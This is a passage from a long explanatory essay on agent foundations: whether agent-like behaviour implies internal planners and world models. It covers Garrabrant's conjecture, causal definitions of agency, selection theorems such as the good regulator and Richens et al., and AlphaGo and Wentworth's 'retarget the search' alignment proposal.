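A lookup table can navigate without containing a planner, but something has to fill in its rows. The plan lister filled in the navigator's table. Some researchers therefore consider a program's origin as well as its behaviour and code.

### Garrabrant's longer conjecture

Garrabrant also conjectured that if someone sees a program behave like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to that person's attention. Garrabrant left the meaning of "agent-like architecture" open. One possible meaning is a system that has a goal and a world model, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

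A giant lookup table is then not a direct counterexample, because the only way to get an agent-like table may be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. This is plausible because filling in the rows at random would almost certainly produce a useless table. Each row of the navigator's table contains one of five outputs, so there are 5¹¹⁵²⁰ (about 10⁸⁰⁵²) possible tables for 3-by-3 grids, and only one matches the navigator exactly.

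A short program with no planner could print all of these tables, including the right one. But nobody would notice the right one unless something picked it out. Its position in the list is a number with thousands of digits, and nobody could know that number without already knowing what the table contains. This is why the conjecture includes the process that draws attention to a program.

Garrabrant compares the conjecture to the claim that correlation does imply causation. If two things are correlated, one may cause the other, they may have a common cause, or the observer may have selected cases where they occur together. Similarly, something must explain why a table's moves match the shortest paths on thousands of grids.

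Garrabrant hoped that probability and causal history would get around Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out procedures that must be right about every program, whereas a probabilistic claim allows rare exceptions, such as a table that coin flips happened to fill in correctly. History helps because the self-referring program e defeats a criterion by running it on e's own text, and that text does not determine where e came from. The version of e that navigates without being flagged fits the longer conjecture, because it contains a whole plan lister and somebody wrote it to defeat the criterion.

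But the conjecture gives engineers no test for agents, because nearly all software has agents in its causal history. People wrote even the program that outputs "stay" on every grid. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is only that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

### The wasp, the pathogen and the timed exploit

One commenter asked Garrabrant about the Sphex wasp, a standard example of an animal with rigid behaviour. In the usual story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, even forty times in a row. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces this account to the naturalist Henri Fabre, who also reported that wasps from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Real wasps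 are therefore a poor example, but the commenter needed only an animal with fixed responses.

Such an animal provides for its young without planning. The commenter asked whether it is not an agent at all or is part of a larger agent that searched over many generations, with the places where the animal's ancestors lived serving as the world model. Garrabrant wanted a notion of architecture broad enough to include evolution, but also suggested that there might be a spectrum, and that evolution might not get much beyond wasp-like behaviour without producing creatures that optimise for themselves.

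Commenting on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Flint raised two similar cases. In one, a pathogen steers a large human population towards coughing without planning anything. In the other, Flint finds an unknown flaw in Linux and programs a computer to wait 24 hours, then use the flaw to take over many other computers. From the outside, the computer seems to be carrying out the attack, but it has no world model and does no planning.

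Adam Jermyn replied that neither system steers the world robustly. The attack stops working once someone fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another. Immune systems and vaccines can likewise defeat a pathogen that doesn't evolve. A pathogen that does evolve raises the same question about natural selection as the wasp does.

Eigil Rischel appealed to the computer's history instead. Very few of a computer's possible starting states contain a working exploit and a script to launch it. Such a state becomes likely only if we include the programmer, who does have a world model. Flint answered that very few arrangements of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen form a person who wants to take over the internet. A short exploit is more likely to form by chance than a whole human being.

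That is true, but neither the exploit nor the programmer formed by chance. Evolution produced people and people write exploits, so exploits with programmers are far more common than exploits without them. A probabilistic conjecture therefore needs probabilities for histories rather than for arrangements of atoms, and nobody in the discussion proposed any. Flint's point that the programmer also needs an explanation does not count against Garrabrant's conjecture, because the programmer already has the architecture the conjecture requires. The pathogen is a harder case, since its history may contain only natural selection.

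### How broad "search" can become

If evolution counts as search, it is hard to say which processes don't. The commenter who brought up the wasp suggested that we could guarantee the conjecture is true by defining "world model" as anything that carries information about the world and "search" as any process that yields information about outcomes. Reaching a specific outcome more often than chance requires information about that outcome, so a search in this broad sense must have supplied it. Another commenter made a similar argument and found it almost trivial, like stating the same thing in two ways.

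Suppose a program fills in the navigator's table by changing rows at random and keeping each change that brings more robots to the target. On the broad reading, this trial and error is as agent-like as running the plan lister. An engineer who learned that a table had an agent-like origin would then know little more than that the table works. Garrabrant saw this danger, noting that the conjecture would be trivial if we defined agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. Garrabrant suggested, only as a possibility, that the idea of a spectrum could give the conjecture some content. If trial and error can't get past a certain level of behaviour without producing a planner, then any behaviour above that level is evidence of a planner somewhere.

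On a narrow reading, black holes are a problem for the conjecture. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that a black hole steers distant matter into a small part of that matter's possible states, yet has no world model or search process. It has no designer or evolutionary history either, so the conjecture needs a definition of agent-like behaviour that excludes black holes.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

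*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that counts how a system came to exist. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The definition excludes black holes and Filan's bottle cap for the same reason.

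Kenton and colleagues express this with causal graphs. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not.

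Each of these variables also has a "mechanism variable", which specifies how it depends on the variables that feed into it. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

```
        +---------------------------------------+
        v                                       |
  decision rule  <------  slipping (p)     cheese odds (q)
        |                      |                |
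        v                      v                v
    choice (D)  ------->  position (X)  --->  cheese (U)
```

The two arrows into the decision rule are the sign of an agent. To find them, an experimenter changes p or q, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and sees whether its rule changes. The advantage of going right is

$$\Pr(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) - \Pr(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (2p-1)(2q-1),$$

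so the mouse should go right when this is positive and left when it is negative.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |

The mouse responds to both changes, but it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its chance of getting cheese no longer depended on where it ended up, it would have no reason to care about the ice, and the arrow from p would disappear. The arrow from q can't be removed in this way, because nothing in the graph depends on the cheese. It would disappear only if the mouse's choice stopped affecting its position, since no choice would then be better than another. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow like this "terminal", meaning that it runs from the mechanism of something the agent values for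 its own sake, here the cheese, to the mechanism of a decision.

They prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and utilities under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available rule and break ties consistently.

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the graph leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as what the mouse values. The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using predictions of their reward from a "critic". A detailed graph of this system contains two agents, while a coarser one contains only one.

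### Frozen programs and the processes that made them

If someone rewires the navigator's motors so that "north" moves the robot south and "south" moves it north, the plan lister doesn't adapt, because its tracing routine still treats "north" as a move north. The distance spreader and the lookup table don't adapt either. By this test, none of the three is an agent, even though the plan lister makes plans.

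We could also treat the walls as a mechanism, since they determine where each move leads, and describe the policy as a rule that assigns a move to each position. Adding a wall then changes the rule, so all three programs count as agents, including the table. Under either description, the three programs get the same verdict as each other, because programs that compute the same function respond identically to whatever they observe. The definition is therefore behavioural when applied to the program alone.

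A definition of agency becomes historical when it includes the process that created the program. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat won't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy itself generally doesn't, because it stays the same once training ends.

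Roman Leventov, in a response to *Discovering Agents*, found it counterintuitive to treat a system's origins as part of the agent, since most people think of agents as physical systems. Leventov also doubted that mechanisms are always separate from individual events. The mouse learns about the ice over many trials, but a person can change policy after a single event, and other people can take this into account.

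### Identical programs with different origins

A more serious objection is that a definition based on origin can classify two copies of the same program differently. The compiler that derived the three navigation rules from a target in the north-east corner would have produced different rules if the motors had been wired differently. A student could write the same three rules as a programming exercise, with no target in mind and no intention of changing them if the motors changed. If the definition counts the process that created the program, the compiler's program is part of an agent that aims for the corner, but the student's program need not be.

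Yet the two programs will make the same move in every situation. Knowing whether such a definition counts a program as an agent doesn't help an engineer predict where the robot will go, and the engineer couldn't find out by reading the code. Origin is not even an intensional property, because two copies of the same text can have different origins.

This is less of a problem for Garrabrant, whose conjecture is about where to look for an architecture and doesn't require classifying either copy as an agent. Garrabrant can treat the student's program as a coincidence. But coincidences are common among short programs, so the conjecture is plausible only for behaviour that would be hard to produce by accident, such as getting 11,520 rows correct.

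Kenton and colleagues can reply that their verdict applies to the larger system. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The larger systems also behave differently, because only the compiler will produce new rules if an engineer gives it the new wiring. This answers the objection as long as the process is still running. If the compiler no longer exists, the two robots have the same future, and the verdicts differ only because of their pasts.

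A program's origin can still be useful evidence when nobody can check the whole program. Suppose a tester finds that 10,000 rows of a navigator's table are correct. If a reliable planner filled in the whole table, the other 1,520 rows are correct too. If someone copied only the tested rows from a planner and filled in the rest at random, about 300 of those will be correct. But origin is only evidence about behaviour here, so someone who could read every row wouldn't need it.

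Another difficulty is that applying the definition to a physical system requires deciding what counts as a policy and as a representation of its effects. Ryan Carey raised this in the comments on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a summary of the paper. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen, and doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that reflexes would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so they reflect a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer for the ant. He also acknowledged that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and thought the experiments were mainly useful for clarifying concepts.

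*Agency from a causal perspective* treats adaptation as a matter of degree, using Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. Everitt wanted to single out "proper agents", whose agency isn't just inherited from whatever made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't. This test depends on what a program can do now rather than on its history, so two identical programs would get the same result.

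## Theorems that infer internal structure from competent behaviour

Behavioural and structural definitions of agency would mostly agree if competent behaviour required a certain kind of structure. A selection theorem proves that any system that performs well enough in some class of environments must have a certain internal feature. Researchers have proved several since 1970. Most show that a competent system's behaviour carries information about its environment, and none shows that the system contains a planner.

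### What a proof would have to show

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* sets conditions for a proof of Wentworth's conjecture that systems which robustly steer the world very likely have a world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as the system gets larger or optimises harder. The mathematical framework must be able to describe everyday life, including environments that the system can only partly observe and that have exponentially many states. It must also describe neural networks and living things without becoming unmanageably large, but it can ignore quantum mechanics.

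The most demanding condition is that "behavior equivalence gets no credit", so a proof that a system acts as if it had a world model doesn't count. Wentworth therefore gives no credit to the coherence theorems, which show that agents with consistent preferences act as if they were maximising expected utility.

This condition is hard to meet because a theorem that assumes only competent behaviour, and allows no exceptions, applies to every program with the same policy. If one of those programs is a lookup table, the theorem can't show that they all have some structure the table lacks. To infer structure, a theorem needs either an assumption about the program itself, such as a limit on its length, or a weaker conclusion that covers most programs instead of all of them.

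### A limit that nobody has proved

Dovetail has sketched a formal version of the conjecture that limits program length. At each step, a program receives an observation from its environment, updates its memory and outputs an action, and the environment changes in response. We run every program in every environment of some class and measure its overall performance up to time t. We then discard every program that falls short of ideal performance by more than δ or is longer than n bits.

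The last ingredient is a function, struct, that gives each program a score for agent-like structure. A lookup table might get 0, while an ideal agent with a world model, a planner and a representation of its values gets 1. The hope is that every remaining program π satisfies

$$\text{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon(t, \delta, n),$$

where ε approaches 0 as t grows and δ shrinks. Anyone who knew a program's length, running time and performance could then calculate a minimum amount of agent structure.

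The length limit is there to exclude tables, which need a row for every possible sequence of observations. But n can't be smaller than the length of an ideal agent, or no program will perform well enough. The environments also need to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a program that followed the left-hand wall would always get through.

The sketch specifies what kind of input and output each function has, but it doesn't define the class of environments, the measure of performance, or how to calculate struct, so no one can prove or refute it yet.

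The grid navigators show how much the theorem depends on struct. Because n stays fixed, a program of at most n bits that always performs perfectly will pass every filter, so the limit requires it to have a score of 1. If the environments are grids and n is large enough to admit the distance spreader, it must score 1, and so must every rewrite of it that fits in n bits. For the theorem to hold, either struct must count all of these programs as full agents, or the environments must include tasks at which they fail. The second option seems more promising, but it works only if harder tasks require a planner, which the theorem was supposed to establish.

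### Good regulators

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved an early selection theorem. A regulator responds to the state s of some system with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z).$$

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system always responds to the same system state with the same action. They call the regulator a model of the system in the sense that its actions are a function of the system's state, r = h(s).

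To see why, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses an action that leads to z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. It could lower the entropy by more often choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall, since this would make the outcome probabilities more unequal. For example, changing two equally likely outcomes to 60 and 40 percent lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes from the same state. It may still mix actions that have the same outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator doesn't, because this adds unnecessary complexity.

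This is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that always shuts a valve keeps the flow at zero whatever the pressure, and counts as a model of the pressure because a constant function is still a function. The conclusion also concerns only which action follows which state, so it can't be used to distinguish between programs with the same policy.

Another problem, according to *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly. A first repair gives the regulator only an observation x, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two observations give the same probabilities for the system's state, the regulator faces the same problem both times, so the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action. Its action is therefore a function of the probabilities P(S | x). It behaves as if it first calculated these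 probabilities, but it needn't actually do so. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later extended the result to regulators that have imperfect knowledge and minimise entropy, which the first repair did not cover.

A second repair comes closer to a result about internal structure. The regulator now receives x, stores a memory m, and later receives y, which determines what kind of decision it faces. It must act on m and y alone. If m holds the minimum information needed for optimal decisions, and the possible decisions are varied enough, m must correspond one-to-one to the probabilities P(S | x).

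The robot with the blurry camera has to go north on map A and east on map B. One image makes map A 80 percent likely, and another makes it 70 percent likely. If the robot only has to choose between these two routes, it goes north after either image, so "north" is all it needs to store. If y can also offer a third route that works 75 percent of the time on either map, the robot should refuse it after the first image and accept it after the second, so it has to store something that distinguishes the two images. With enough alternatives of different reliability, it has to store the probability itself, or something equivalent.

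Part of this conclusion holds for every program with the robot's policy, because a program that responds differently to the same y must have been in different internal states beforehand. But the claim that m contains nothing else depends on the assumption of minimal memory, since a robot could make the same decisions while storing the whole image. The theorem also doesn't determine how the program encodes the probabilities or whether it uses them to predict anything.

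### Controllers and information

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more specific result, the internal model principle, in 1976. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes it as a formal version, for linear control systems, of the idea that regulation requires modelling. Roughly, if a controller cancels a disturbance completely, and would still do so if the system differed slightly from its design, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant disturbance, the copy is a running total of past errors.

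Suppose a room loses heat at a constant rate d. One controller sets the heater's power to K times the current error, which is the target temperature minus the actual one. The heater has to supply d to keep the temperature steady, so the temperature settles d/K below the target. Another controller sets the power to c times the sum of all past errors. This sum stops changing only when the error is zero, at which point it equals d/c. The controller's memory therefore reflects the heat loss, although nothing has measured it.

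An experimenter could establish this conclusion from outside the controller by feeding it a constant error and observing that the power it requests keeps rising. A program that stores every past error and adds them all up again at each step would respond in the same way, although it doesn't keep a running total. The principle therefore constrains the function from past errors to power, which many programs with different structures can compute.

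Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a theorem in 2004 that measures how much information a controller needs. As *Proof Explained* sets out, it concerns an initial state X, an action A and a final state Y. A "blind" policy chooses its action without any information about X. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve, from any initial distribution of states. Then every policy satisfies

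$$H(X) - H(Y) \le B + I(X;A),$$

where I(X;A) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the action reveals about the initial state.

The proof starts with the occasions on which a policy chooses a particular action. On those occasions, the policy does the same as a blind policy that always chooses that action, so it reduces entropy by at most B. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B. By definition, H(X|A) = H(X) − I(X;A), and H(Y|A) is at most H(Y) because knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty. Combining these gives the theorem.

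For example, suppose a computer picks a five-bit string at random and a player enters a five-bit string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A player who sees none of the computer's string can reduce the output's entropy only from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first bit can reduce it to 4.85, and one who sees all five can copy them and reduce it to zero. In this game B is 1 bit, because always entering the same string merges at most two possible outputs into one. So if a player removes all 5 bits of entropy, their choices must share at least 4 bits of information with the computer's string.

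The converse doesn't hold, because a player's choices can share information with the string without removing entropy. For example, a player who sees the whole string and always enters its opposite, with every 0 and 1 swapped, makes choices that share all 5 bits with the original string but removes no entropy. Mutual information is also a property of the policy, so every program that makes the same choices has the same amount.

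*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) calculates how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. Suppose the environment has n states and m actions, and all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. If rewards depend on the state and are not all equal, the optimal policy reveals exactly n log₂ m bits. There are mⁿ policies that assign an action to each state, and each is uniquely optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, apart from a negligible set with ties. Learning which policy is optimal therefore leaves only a fraction 1/mⁿ of the possible environments.

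With eight states and four actions, this comes to 16 bits, exactly enough to write the policy as a list of eight moves. Those bits give only partial knowledge of the transition probabilities, which are real numbers and would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly. The paper "makes no claims about the form or implementation" of a world model.

### Reading a world model off a policy

A policy that can pursue many goals reveals more about the environment than a policy for one goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from such a policy. The paper uses "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of s, a and s′. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term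 for video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

They make four assumptions:

1. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and an agent can get from any state to any other.
2. The agent sees the whole state. Its policy takes in a goal and the history so far, and returns an action without any randomness.
3. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
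4. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

From the policy alone, we can then calculate an estimate P̂ for each transition, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose the robot is on an icy grid. When it tries to move north from cell c, it reaches the next cell with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays where it is. We don't know this probability, but we can give the robot a compound goal that lets it choose between two tasks. It can either go north first and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts to move north from c, or go east first and then succeed more than k times in ten such attempts.

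The robot's first move commits it to one of the tasks. After that, it can only keep returning to c and trying again, so its chance of success depends on the ice. We only need to know its first move for each value of k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 78% | East |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | East |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | North |

The first move changes from east to north at k = 8, so the estimate is 8/10 = 0.8, which is 0.05 above the true probability of 0.75. Each attempt counts as two subgoals and the first move as one, so n is 21 and the theorem's bound on the error is 0.137. With 100 attempts, the change comes at k = 75, so the estimate is exact, and the bound falls to 0.043.

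The robot doesn't have to be perfect. If δ is 0.2, it may choose either task when k is 7, because the worse task's 47 percent chance of success is more than 0.8 times the better task's 53 percent. It still has to choose correctly when k is 6 or 8, so the estimate is either 0.7 or 0.8. With 100 attempts, a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent gives the same maximum error, 0.137, as a perfect robot with ten attempts.

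An agent that pursues only immediate goals reveals much less. If the robot only has to reach a certain cell on its next move, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for such goals gives no useful bounds on any transition probability.

They also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

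### Whether a lookup table contains a world model

The procedure does not depend on how the robot chooses its first move. A programmer could run a planner on all eleven goals, from k = 0 to k = 10, and store the first moves in a table, with "east" in the first eight rows and "north" in the last three. The procedure would estimate a probability of 0.8 from these rows, just as it does from the planner. To also carry out the tasks, the table needs rows for the later moves, but these depend only on the goal, the robot's cell and whether it has made its first move. A lookup table can therefore satisfy the fourth assumption as well as a planner can for any finite list of such goals.

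The table therefore contains a world model in the theorem's sense. But it has no part that predicts the results of actions, so it fails the separable-world-model criterion from earlier sections.

The table isn't a counterexample to the theorem. Richens and colleagues define an agent as containing a world model if its policy determines the transition probabilities, and they state that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan. By this definition, containing a world model is an extensional property, since all programs with the same policy share it. Flint's interleaved agent, which never stores a lasting model of the world, would also contain one if it were competent at enough goals. The table does refute a stronger reading of the paper's title, that every general agent must have a component that works as a model.

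The procedure of Richens and colleagues is the same for every agent and environment and has no access to the environment, so it can't have supplied the figure of 0.8 for the ice. This matters because the extensional sense would be too weak to be interesting if a clever enough procedure could find a world model anywhere, just as Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps found algorithms in untrained networks. By contrast, as Richens and colleagues point out, researchers usually fit a probe to a particular network, so it may be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe.

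So the table does contain the information about the ice, but it can't apply that information to a new goal. If someone asks the robot to cross three icy cells within five moves, a planner can calculate the robot's chances from the transition probabilities, but the table has no row for this goal. An engineer could extract the probabilities from the table and build a planner that uses them, but the new program would be doing the planning.

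Because the property is extensional, we can calculate the estimates without access to the program's code or weights. Rice's theorem rules out a general check for such properties, but if a program always answers, eleven questions per transition are enough to calculate the estimates for ten attempts. We can't learn from the answers alone whether the estimates are right, because this depends on the program's competence, which the theorem behind them assumes.

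The procedure also assumes that we know which goal the agent is pursuing. Richens and colleagues compare it with planning, which finds a policy given an environment and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the goal given the environment and the policy. Their procedure finds the environment given the policy and the goal. A version of it can also recover what an agent believes about its environment, but that version assumes from the start that the agent has a world model and acts nearly optimally according to it.

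### Changing environments

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved an earlier, related theorem in 2024. Richens and colleagues summarise it as showing that any agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The later theorem is about new goals in the same environment, and they argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

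For example, suppose a buzzer and a light in the robot's world always come on together. The transition probabilities are the same whether the buzzer triggers the light or the light triggers the buzzer, and the robot can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which. But if someone disconnects the buzzer, the robot needs to know which one triggers the other to predict whether the light will still come on.

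The theorem's premise is about how well an agent adapts, and a table that lists the right policy for each change in advance could satisfy it. Anything the theorem implies about a planner therefore also applies to that table, even though a causal model may sound more like internal structure than a list of probabilities does.

### Partial views and memory

Wentworth's conditions rule out theorems that assume the agent sees everything, and in 2025 Richens and colleagues left open what happens when it doesn't. Several newer results address this question. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav allow hidden states but assume that an experimenter can reset the environment and question the agent repeatedly in the same situation. They recover a model that predicts observations and show that imperfect resets add only a small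 error.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers hidden states and agents that choose at random. Its result also holds for less general agents. In the example with ten attempts, each goal is a choice between 1,024 sequences, one for every possible order of successes and failures. The new proof uses only goals of width 2, meaning that each is made up of two different subgoals.

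Nayebi requires good performance only on average, and replaces compound goals with bets. A bet names a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "after north, north, east, the camera will show a door". The agent bets for or against this result, and then the environment carries out the actions. If the result has probability ½ + m or ½ − m, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate, is

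$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

A small average shortfall therefore means that the agent rarely makes the worse bet when the odds are clear.

This leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose the robot sees the same blank wall after two different journeys. After the first journey, the chance of a door is 0.8, and after the second it is 0.2. If the robot's memory is the same both times, it must bet the same way both times, so it wins half the time on average, whichever way it bets. A robot that remembered the difference would win 80 percent of the time, so the first robot's shortfall is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5 percent. Any robot with a smaller shortfall on these bets must have a memory that distinguishes the two journeys.

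A perfect bettor would bet on the door whether its chance was 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that simple bets can't in general reveal the probabilities themselves, even if the agent always makes the best bet. To find them, we can let the agent choose between the door and a lottery with known odds, and vary the odds. With ten lotteries, a perfect bettor's choices reveal each probability to within 0.05.

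Nayebi's conclusions about memory do not meet Wentworth's demand for internal structure, because the requirement to distinguish histories follows from the policy. Any program that later responds differently to two histories must tell them apart, however it works. Even a lookup table that uses the robot's whole history as its key distinguishes the two journeys.

The same goes for what Nayebi calls "informational modularity". An agent that faces several separate groups of tasks must remember the distinctions that matter for each group. It doesn't need a separate module for each, since a single undivided record of everything it has seen would be enough. Nayebi also shows that two agents that make nearly perfect bets must have equivalent memories, but only if neither distinguishes more histories than it needs to. So the strongest conclusion about the program's internal structure depends on an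 assumption about that structure, as in the repaired good regulator theorem.

### The missing search process

None of these theorems shows that a competent agent contains a search process. Richens and colleagues come nearest, because they assume an agent that can accept any compound goal and return a good action. Such an agent already has much the same interface as a search process in Wentworth's sense, which turns goals into plans, but the theorem doesn't show that a separate module inside the agent has this interface. The theorems also don't show that an agent stores an objective, since in most of them the goal is supplied from outside or the researcher already knows it.

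A researcher in *Tomorrow can be brighter than today* asks which proof strategies could give selection theorems about structure, not just behaviour. One candidate is to make assumptions about resources, which can exclude lookup tables without mentioning planners. Apart from requiring minimal memory, the theorems proved so far don't limit a program's length or running time. Flint suggests that the most efficient agents might have to separate modelling from planning. This would be a theorem of the kind needed, but nobody has proved it.

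A limit on program length would have to be tight, because the results on obfuscation suggest that allowing moderately longer programs would admit some that behave identically to shorter ones but hide their structure from any efficient check. A theorem about most programs could treat these as rare exceptions, but it would have to specify the probability of each program, for instance by how often training produces it. Wentworth's "very likely" depends on such probabilities, and neither the conjecture nor any of the proved theorems provides them.

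## What structural criteria predict about real systems

A structural criterion can fail as a definition of agency and still help engineers predict what a particular system will do. There are three useful things it might predict:

1. **New inputs:** what the system will do on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. **Extra computation:** whether the system will do better with more computing time.
3. **Modification:** what will happen if someone changes part of the system, such as its goal.

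### Why programs with the same behaviour can respond differently

Two programs that compute the same function behave identically on every input, so knowing a program's structure helps engineers predict its behaviour only because they have usually seen a small part of that behaviour. Harwood made this point in the comments on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. If a program could face more inputs than it has room to store, a pure lookup table must fail on some of them, so an engineer who knows that the program is a table can expect failures that testing hasn't found. Harwood accepted that the difference in structure matters little if two programs agree on every conceivable input.

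Extra computation and modification can reveal a difference even then. Changing a program's time limit or editing its text produces a new program, and two programs that computed the same function before the change may not do so afterwards. If m is the change, then

$$\varphi_p \simeq \varphi_q \quad \text{does not imply} \quad \varphi_{m(p)} \simeq \varphi_{m(q)}.$$

Suppose the robot is in the south-west corner of the 3-by-3 grid with a wall in the centre, and the target is in the north-east corner. If an engineer stops the plan lister after 50 plans, it has to output "stay", but if the engineer allows 90, it outputs "north". Extra time makes no difference to the lookup table, which finds its row at once. If the motor for moving west fails, the engineer can delete "west" from the plan lister's list of moves, and the program will look for routes that avoid it. The table has no such list, so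 someone would have to recalculate every row whose route goes west at any point, even if its first move is in another direction.

Neural networks can produce the same output with different internals. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that draw the same picture. Some had evolved as people repeatedly chose pictures they liked, while others had been trained by gradient descent to copy the finished picture. When the researchers changed individual weights, the evolved networks' pictures tended to change in orderly ways, while the trained networks' pictures tended to become distorted.

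Safety may depend only on behaviour if nobody alters the system, but engineers retrain AI systems, give them more computing time and connect them to new tools. Two systems that are equally safe today may not be equally safe after the same upgrade, which weakens Shimi's case for a purely behavioural definition. Shimi could reply that an upgrade is one more environment, but then a system's "behaviour" would include how it responds to edits to its program text, which depends on how that text is written.

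### AlphaGo and retargeting

Ngo's real example in the exchange with Shimi was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* describes its three main parts. A policy network, which first learned from human games, proposes moves. A value network estimates the current player's chance of winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both networks to explore many possible continuations of the game.

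The value network is still very good at Go without the tree search. Ngo argued that it would be wrong to describe the network alone as searching through many possible games, although that description fits the full system. An observer would find it hard to tell the two apart from their play, but Ngo thought knowing the difference was very useful for predicting what each would do in positions nobody had observed.

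The full system and its value network are not same-function programs, since they sometimes choose different moves. The full system can also examine more continuations if it has longer, while the value network performs a fixed calculation for each position. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how many Elo points tree search adds in two chess programs of this type, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91 percent.

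| | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes using a system's structure to change its goal. The proposal, "retarget the search", assumes that a capable AI system contains a concept of something its developers want, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that accepts different goals. Engineers would find both and make the concept the goal of the search. If this worked, it wouldn't matter whether training had given the system some other objective.

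Wentworth acknowledged that either assumption could fail and that developers would still have to choose the right goal. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence. But if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, a system without one might be less dangerous.

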